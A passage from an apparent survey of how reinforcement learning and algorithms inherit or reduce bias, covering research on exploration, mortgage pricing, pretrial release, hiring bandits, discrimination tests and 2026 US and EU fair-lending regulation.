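The same arithmetic applies to unwanted behaviour. If training reduces a prejudiced answer from 2 percent of responses to 0.1 percent, a short test will probably miss it, but it has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 responses.

### Choosing among strategies

More recent work suggests that reinforcement learning can do more than settle on one habit. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a small model two kinds of arithmetic puzzle. In some, the model had to apply a series of operations to a number, which suits working forwards. In others, it had to find the starting number from the result, which suits working backwards. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on short puzzles with examples of one strategy or both, then trained them on longer puzzles with reinforcement learning.

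| Strategies in the examples | Accuracy on short puzzles, before reinforcement learning | Accuracy on longer puzzles, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | About 80% | About 60% |
| Backwards only | About 80% | About 50% |
| Both | About 80% | At least 95% |

The three models looked equally good before reinforcement learning. The one that had seen both strategies had been choosing between them at random, and it learned through reinforcement learning to match the strategy to the puzzle. When 90 percent of the puzzles called for working forwards, it worked forwards in about 90 percent of its answers. It also got better at carrying out each strategy, but the researchers saw no new strategies emerge.

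The formats in the *Echo Chamber* experiment all solved the same kind of problem, so one could replace the rest. Here, each strategy worked best on some puzzles, so keeping both was useful. A model that has learned only one way of judging loan applicants may likewise have no better method to switch to, even if the reward favours fair decisions.

### Evidence that training can add abilities

Reinforcement learning may still be able to produce something new. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which models first learned separate operations, such as f and g. Reinforcement learning then taught them to combine these as f(g(x)), a combination they had not seen before, and the skill carried over to new settings. Qu also cites Bansal and colleagues (2026), who applied reinforcement learning directly to partly pretrained models. This could improve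 pass@k even with many tries, whereas training that began with supervised fine-tuning tended to concentrate the model on answers it already favoured.

Qu argues that the outcome depends on whether the base model can carry out each step of a solution and whether it ever produces a complete one. If it does both, reinforcement learning makes complete solutions more common. If it knows the steps but almost never combines them correctly, there may be no reward to learn from. For example, if training makes 8 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts can expect eight rewards, while one that succeeds once in 100,000 will probably get none. In Qu's tests on three small models, some that had mastered every step still failed to improve for this reason. A modest number of examples showing how to combine the steps made large gains possible.

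A different approach is to reward partial progress. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in 64 attempts each. A second copy of the model scored each new attempt from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a solution written by a person. The researchers converted these scores to rewards between 0 and 1, so a score of 3 earned 0.5 even if the final answer was wrong. The model being trained never saw the written solution. The method improved results with one attempt and with many, and gave later training with ordinary rewards a better starting point.

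The base model might still have been able to solve a problem that it failed 64 times. If it solves a problem once in 100 tries on average, it has a 53 percent chance of failing 64 times in a row. The reward also gave the model information from the human solutions, so it didn't discover everything alone. Still, the experiment shows that a better reward can extend what a model reliably finds. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* suggests that longer training may help too.

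None of this is evidence of a fixed ceiling on ability. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of the time and called for more exploration and longer training. By late 2026, AI systems could solve mathematical problems far harder than those in the 2025 tests. The limits found in 2025 were therefore not permanent, though this progress doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

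### When an option's name affects exploration

Rewards can correct an inherited belief only if the agent tries the options it expects to be worse. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested whether the names of options stop language models from doing this. They gave the models a bandit problem with three options worth 75, 50 and 25 points. In the main results, each option always gave the same reward, so trying each one once was enough to find the best.

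In some runs the names were random codes, and in others they suggested which options would do well. In a farming version, for example, the names were "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert". The names were helpful when the most promising one had the highest reward, and misleading when the researchers swapped the best and worst. The table gives each model's regret in a task about recommending clothes, scaled so that 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst.

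| Agent | Random codes | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

UCB1, a standard algorithm that adds an exploration bonus and ignores names, scored 0.15. With misleading names, Qwen and OLMo chose the worst option most of the time. Gemini usually explored well in the simpler tasks, but the names misled it in this one, where it had to consider users' preferences and the climate.

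The models explored much more when the researchers made all the rewards negative. An agent that expects positive scores will try other options after scoring −25, even when −25 is the best score available. This resembles the Toma City game, in which an agent's starting expectations affected how soon it moved on to another group. Names also had less influence when rewards were negative.

Each condition had only ten runs, and the models' weights stayed fixed, as in the hiring game. The researchers attribute the effect to associations from pretraining. That is plausible, but they tested only models that had already received further training, so they can't tell which stage produced the effect.

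The finding still suggests a third way for a base model to influence reinforcement learning, besides its starting probabilities and its role in the reward model. If a model avoids an option because of its name, it will gather little evidence during training to correct the mistake. The names of social groups could have the same effect, which would fit the hiring game result, where real group names produced more consistent sorting.

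Warning the models that names might be misleading increased exploration slightly, and adding an instruction to explore increased it significantly. Both prompts usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and raised it when the names were helpful. Replacing names with codes involves a similar trade-off. It would protect OLMo from misleading names, but OLMo's regret was 0.47 with codes, compared with 0.07 with helpful names.

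## Are algorithmic decisions freer of bias than human ones?

A learning system that inherits bias may still be less biased than the people who would decide in its place, so evidence of inherited bias does not settle whether an organisation should stop using it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms could greatly reduce discrimination if the law regulates how people build them.

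### The case for algorithms

It is hard to prove that a person has discriminated. A manager who hires few women may lie about the reason or may not know it, and nobody can repeat the decision with the applicant's sex changed. But an investigator can change one feature of an application, rerun the algorithm and see whether its decision changes. The investigator can also examine the training data and the outcome that the designers chose to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that investigators can therefore trace a disparity to its source, which may be the data, the choice of outcome or real differences between groups that arose elsewhere.

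The contrast is slightly overstated, because researchers can test human recruiters by sending them fictitious applications. Kline and colleagues (2022) used this method to find discrimination against Black applicants across a range of firms and industries. But such experiments reveal a pattern over many applications and can't explain any individual decision.

Kleinberg and colleagues also claim that a well-designed algorithm removes the bias of unstructured human judgement, since it has no taste for discrimination and no ulterior motive. Correcting biased data may require information about race. Suppose teachers score Black students 5 points lower than equally able white students in recommendation letters. An algorithm given applicants' race can learn from later college grades that a Black student with a score of 70 tends to do as well as a white student with 75. Without that information,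 it would treat every score of 70 the same and underestimate the Black students.

The researchers call it naïve, "even dangerous", to equate "algorithmic" with "objective". The benefits would depend on companies storing the training data and every other component and letting investigators examine them. Without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

Their analysis covers systems that use training data to produce a scoring rule, and they note that other kinds of algorithm need separate analysis. A lending agent that keeps learning is harder to investigate. An investigator who wanted to repeat one of its decisions would need a copy of its policy from that day and, if it explores at random, the probability it gave to each action. Recording those probabilities would make a bank easier to audit, because exploration shows what happens when similar applicants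 get different answers.

### The case against

A faulty program can affect more people than a prejudiced loan officer at one branch because it can reach applicants at every company that uses it, as with the health program that ranked patients by cost. Amazon drew wide criticism for a program that marked down résumés containing the word "women". More capable systems are not always fairer. Language models sorted invented groups into jobs more strongly than people did.

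People may also complain less when a computer discriminates than when a person does. *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* reviews experiments in which people were less angry about sexist recruitment decisions made by an algorithm than about those made by human recruiters. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* sees some promise in algorithmic decisions, but warns that they will reproduce or worsen disparities if their inputs are flawed.

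Both sides accept that bad data and badly chosen goals produce biased systems. They disagree about whether algorithmic decisions are less biased than human ones in practice, and settling that requires comparing real systems with real people.

### Mortgages from people and from programs

The best-known comparison concerns American home loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee mortgage lenders against credit losses. Their fee depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers match on both but pay different interest rates, the difference must come from how the lender sets its prices, because the lender doesn't carry the credit risk.

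*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) found that Latinx and African-American borrowers paid interest rates 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) higher than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home. The gap was 5.3 basis points at *fintech* lenders, which process applications by algorithm, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019). On a $300,000 loan, these gaps come to about $237 and $159 in the first year.

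The difference in rejections was clearer. Face-to-face lenders rejected minority applicants about 6 percent more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no gap. A lender with a guarantee gives up profit when it turns away an acceptable borrower, so the researchers attributed these rejections to bias among loan officers. They estimated that this bias led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applicants from 2009 to 2015.

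However, the estimates for fintech lenders changed a great deal between versions of the paper:

| Version | Extra interest on purchase loans, in basis points | Extra interest at fintech lenders |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018, abstract | 8 | 8 |
| March 2018, introduction | 8 | 1 |
| October 2018 | 6 to 9 | 6 to 9 |
| June 2019 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Published, 2022 | "Significantly higher" rates | Similar to other lenders on guaranteed loans |

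The abstract and introduction of the March 2018 draft contradict each other, and the October 2018 draft reports gaps of the same size at both kinds of lender. The published version (Bartlett et al., 2022) reports that fintech lenders had smaller gaps only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). It estimates the total cost to minority borrowers at over $450 million a year, compared with $765 million in the 2019 version, and its abstract no longer mentions rejections. Every version reports that minority borrowers paid higher rates, but the versions do not consistently show that algorithms set fairer prices.

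The 2019 paper suggests that algorithms may not reduce discrimination in prices because lenders of both kinds may charge more where they face little competition, or to borrowers who seem unlikely to compare offers. A pricing program that maximises profit has the same reason to do this as a salesperson does. Removing the loan officer can remove a prejudice that costs the lender money, but profitable discrimination will remain unless someone changes the program's goal.

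The gap also depends on what researchers count as the price. Bhutta and Hizmo (2021) studied federally insured loans and found that differences in *discount points*, the upfront fees borrowers can pay for a lower rate, offset minority borrowers' higher interest rates. National Mortgage Professional's *Fintech Mortgage Proven To Reduce Racial Bias In Lending* describes a study that found little or no gap in fintech lenders' terms after adjusting for loan size as well as credit risk. Adjusting for loan size is reasonable if lenders charge higher rates on small loans to cover fixed costs, but it would also hide any unjustified markup on those loans.

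Borrowers were also not randomly assigned to lenders. People who apply online may be more likely to compare offers, which would get them lower rates whether a person or a program set those rates.

### Deciding who waits for trial in jail

Courts offer a better comparison, because an algorithm and a judge can assess the same defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied New York judges' pretrial release decisions and trained an algorithm to predict which defendants posed the greatest risk if released. By jailing the riskiest defendants first, the courts could in principle have jailed 42 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. African-Americans and Hispanics, who made up nine in ten of those in jail, would have gained the most.

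Selective labels are a problem too, since nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers partly solved this by comparing lenient and strict judges who saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 people and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm can pick ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all on record. If the remaining 80 commit fewer crimes than the 80 whom the strict judge released, the algorithm chose better. The 42 percent figure also depends on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records.

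The result is strong evidence that judges misjudge risk, but weaker evidence that they are prejudiced, because the gain comes from more accurate predictions for everyone. Judges may also have aims that the algorithm did not include, such as keeping a parent with a child. The figure applies only if courts always follow the algorithm, and real judges can overrule it.

### Who gains from a more accurate model

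Greater accuracy doesn't always benefit disadvantaged groups. Fuster and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, used American mortgage data to compare a traditional statistical model of default with a more flexible machine learning model. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In the researchers' model of the credit market, the switch widened differences in interest rates both between and within groups.

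A more accurate lending model can widen the gap between groups without making any error. Suppose an old model gives two applicants the same 10 percent chance of default, and a better one gives them 6 and 14 percent. The first will now get a cheaper loan and the second a more expensive one. If past inequality has left more members of one group in the second applicant's position, the gap will widen. Fuster and colleagues compared one model with another, so their result doesn't show whether either is fairer than a loan officer.

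### Hiring as a bandit problem

None of these systems learned by reinforcement. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about one that did, because it compares human screeners with two algorithms, only one of which explored. It uses records from a Fortune 500 company choosing whom to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science.

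One algorithm used supervised learning to predict each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and always chose the applicants with the best predictions. It kept adding new results to its training data, but never chose anyone in order to learn. The other treated hiring as a *contextual bandit*, a bandit problem in which the agent sees information about each option before choosing. It used an *upper confidence bound* (UCB), which scores applicants by an optimistic estimate of their chances:

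score = predicted chance of being hired + bonus for uncertainty

Suppose the company has interviewed 400 people with one kind of background and hired 25 percent of them, and interviewed 25 people with another and hired 20 percent. The margins of error are about 2 and 8 percentage points. If the bonus equals the margin of error, the scores are 27 and 28, so the UCB algorithm interviews the person with the less familiar background. The bonus depends on how much the company still has to learn about a group, not on which group it is, so if the company had interviewed 400 people with the second background and still hired 20 percent, their score would drop to 22 and the algorithm would prefer the other applicant.

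| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human screeners | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| UCB | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms chose people who were much more likely to get the job than those the human screeners chose, and both selected more women. But the supervised algorithm cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the exploring one more than doubled it. Both used the same records, so the difference came from whether the algorithm was designed to give weight to learning.

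Li and colleagues conclude that a company need not choose between diversity and quality. That is true when the algorithms are compared with these human screeners, but there may still be a trade-off between the two algorithms, because the supervised one would yield 320 hires per 1,000 interviews and the UCB one 270. Part of that difference may result from exploring, and an employer that keeps hiring could make up for it later. In an extension, Li and colleagues found that exploring algorithms also learned more effectively about simulated changes in applicants' quality.

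### How the hiring study dealt with missing outcomes

The company had hiring results only for people it had interviewed, so the researchers checked their findings in three ways. The first check looked only at interviewed applicants. Those with high scores from either algorithm were much more likely to be hired than those with low scores. How strongly human screeners favoured an applicant was almost unrelated to whether that applicant was hired, and if anything the relationship was negative.

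They then used importance weighting to estimate results for the whole applicant pool, which produced the hiring rates in the table. Unrecorded confounders are less of a threat here than in a hospital, because the screeners had never met the applicants and saw largely the same résumé information as the algorithms.

The remaining check relied on the company assigning applicants to screeners at random. If screeners could spot talent that the data didn't show, the few people who got past a strict screener should have done better than those approved by a lenient one, but they did not. Among borderline applicants, who got an interview only because their screener was lenient, those with high UCB scores had better results and were more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

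When the researchers withheld race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm, UCB, it still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the human screeners had. Withholding this information mainly raised the share of Asian applicants and lowered that of White applicants. UCB also selected better candidates than a supervised algorithm with quotas for each group.

Two important limits of the study are that the algorithms never chose real interviewees and could learn only from people the company had interviewed. If the UCB algorithm picked someone the human screeners had rejected, it received no result. Its exploration therefore depended on the variety in past human decisions, as with any agent that learns offline.

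The reward is also a human decision. An applicant counts as a success if the company's interviewers make an offer and the applicant accepts, so an algorithm that predicts hiring will learn the interviewers' prejudices as well as their good judgement. Li and colleagues tested this concern using the performance ratings and promotions of a small number of employees. The algorithms' scores matched these outcomes better than the scores of a model that imitated the human recruiters. However, managers also decide ratings and promotions, and the researchers cite a study in which managers wrongly judged women to have less potential.

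### Choosing a measure that works for both

A group's share of interviews doesn't show on its own whether a decision-maker was fair, because the share also depends on who applied and how qualified they were. A common alternative is the *outcome test*, which compares how different groups fared after a favourable decision. If a bank's minority borrowers repay more often than its other borrowers, the bank may have held minority applicants to a higher standard.

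But the test can give the wrong answer. Suppose a bank approves everyone with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. Half its borrowers in group A have a 98 percent chance and half have 82 percent, so on average 90 percent repay. All its borrowers in group B have an 82 percent chance. Group A repays more often, which suggests discrimination against A, even though the bank applied the same standard to everyone.

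Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, found signs of this problem in records of police stops in California. The usual test indicated discrimination against White people in a third of the state's large police agencies. Their own test indicates discrimination only when group differences in outcomes and in decisions both suggest that one group faces a harsher standard. Using it, they found consistent evidence of discrimination against racial minorities. In the bank example, their test would not indicate discrimination if group A also had the higher approval rate.

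*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for both people and algorithms of whether a decision-maker favours members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, regardless of intent or of whether anyone considered group membership. This suits a comparison of the two better than measuring how much race influenced a decision, because an algorithm that is not given race as an input could pass a test of direct influence and still disadvantage a group through its use of postcodes or spending data.

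The measure still requires a way to judge who is similarly qualified. For applicants whom nobody approved, that judgment relies on predictions, whose errors can make a biased system look fair.

### When people and systems decide together

Organisations usually combine human and algorithmic judgement, although most comparisons treat them as alternatives. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which 94 percent of employers in the US, UK and Germany used automated tools to filter or rank applicants, and a 2020 study which found that algorithms rarely made the final hiring decision. The outcome for an applicant therefore depends on how people respond to the system's advice.

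Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that an AI system can amplify a small human bias and pass it on to people who did not share it. Their study, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, had 1,401 participants. In one experiment, people briefly saw a group of faces and judged whether it was more sad or more happy on average. They chose "more sad" slightly too often, 53 percent of the time, and an AI system trained on their answers did so 65 percent of the time. When new participants saw that system's answers, their own rate of "more sad" answers rose from about 50 to 56 percent.

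The influence was stronger than that of other people's judgements, and participants often underestimated it. In another experiment, people who saw AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of them white men, became more likely to pick a white man as a financial manager. These were short tasks with little at stake, and a recruiter may take more care. The results still undermine the idea that a human reviewer provides an independent check, because the system's advice can change the reviewer's judgement.

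Kleinberg and colleagues note that a combined process has the advantage that it can record every case in which a person overrules the algorithm. An employer could then check whether managers overrule it more often for some groups. The records would not show when managers agreed with the system because they had adopted its bias.

### When lenders make the same mistakes

Even if an algorithm is fairer than the average loan officer, replacing many different people with similar programs could leave some applicants worse off. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10 percent of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject one creditworthy applicant in 1,000, but if they make the same mistakes, all three will reject 100 in 1,000. Each lender is equally accurate in both cases, so auditing one lender at a time would not reveal the difference.

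Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat (2026), in *Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies*, analyse shared mistakes in a theoretical model. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data* (2025), sets out how such mistakes arise. Each borrower has an *opacity* ω (omega) between 0 and 1, which describes how hard it is to assess them. A lender with screening precision α recognises a good borrower as good if

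ω < β + α(1 − β)

where β is a feature of the basic technology that all lenders share. With β = 0.5, a lender with α = 0.2 recognises good borrowers whose opacity is below 0.6, and a lender with α = 0.6 recognises those below 0.8. A good borrower with an opacity of 0.9 fails with both. In this model, a less precise lender never recognises a good borrower whom a more precise one misses, so applying to more lenders of the same quality doesn't help.

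Nordqvist (2026), in *Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs*, explains that the market offers a fairly smooth range of services and rates when the models' mistakes are independent, but splits into three parts when they are shared: cheap loans with basic checks, more expensive loans from lenders that pay for careful screening, and very expensive loans with no checks. Everyone gets credit in the basic version of the analysis, so the harm comes from the price they pay.

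The average borrower may pay more even if rates fall within parts of the market. In a hypothetical example, 90 percent of borrowers pay 5 percent interest and the rest pay 15 percent, for an average of 6 percent. If both rates drop by half a percentage point but 30 percent of borrowers now need the more expensive loans, the average rises to 7.5 percent.

AI can also help by making hard-to-assess borrowers cheaper to screen. Specialist lenders can then serve people who previously had only the most expensive loans, and competition lowers rates for those who remain. Sharing data about borrowers who are already easy to assess has mixed effects and can harm the people with the highest costs.

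The model doesn't include social groups or estimate how similar real lenders' mistakes are. Its results would apply to discrimination if a group's members were harder to assess, for example because past exclusion had left them with short credit records. Human lenders can share mistakes too, since an applicant can face the same prejudice at many banks if it is common among loan officers, as Kline and colleagues' findings about employers suggest. Algorithms would make matters worse if they shared more errors than the people they replace, but this has not yet been measured.

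### Is anyone doing the testing?

The case for algorithms depends on someone examining them. American lenders have had a legal reason to examine theirs because the law recognises two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more than another. As Bartlett and colleagues explain, a lender can defend such a rule as a legitimate business necessity unless a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same goal. Disparate impact is especially relevant to algorithms because a system can produce unequal results without using race.

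In 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) narrowed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups in Massachusetts sued to overturn the changes. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, Rouzer (2026) lists three main objections: the new rule ends liability for disparate impact under the regulation, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and prohibits some types of credit programme for disadvantaged groups. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes a growing legal fight over the rule.

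The restriction on special credit programmes could also leave lenders with fewer repayment records from people whom banks used to refuse.

Other agencies have taken a similar position on disparate impact. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August 2026. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of race. The change to Regulation B also doesn't by itself prevent disparate impact claims over home loans, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a separate law, the Fair Housing Act, allows them. But borrowers who sue must connect a specific practice to the disparity, which is difficult without access to the lender's system.

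Bank supervisors could require the tests even if no borrower sues. On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examining how banks use AI in ordinary business. The campaign group Better Markets objects that the framework ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners can use existing tools, although recent federal guidance did not set rules for AI.

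Banks' internal policies often lag behind their use of AI to rate applicants and write up loan proposals, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers will have to examine training data for possible biases and design the systems to keep automatic records, which comes close to the conditions that Kleinberg and colleagues set. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for credit scoring until December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
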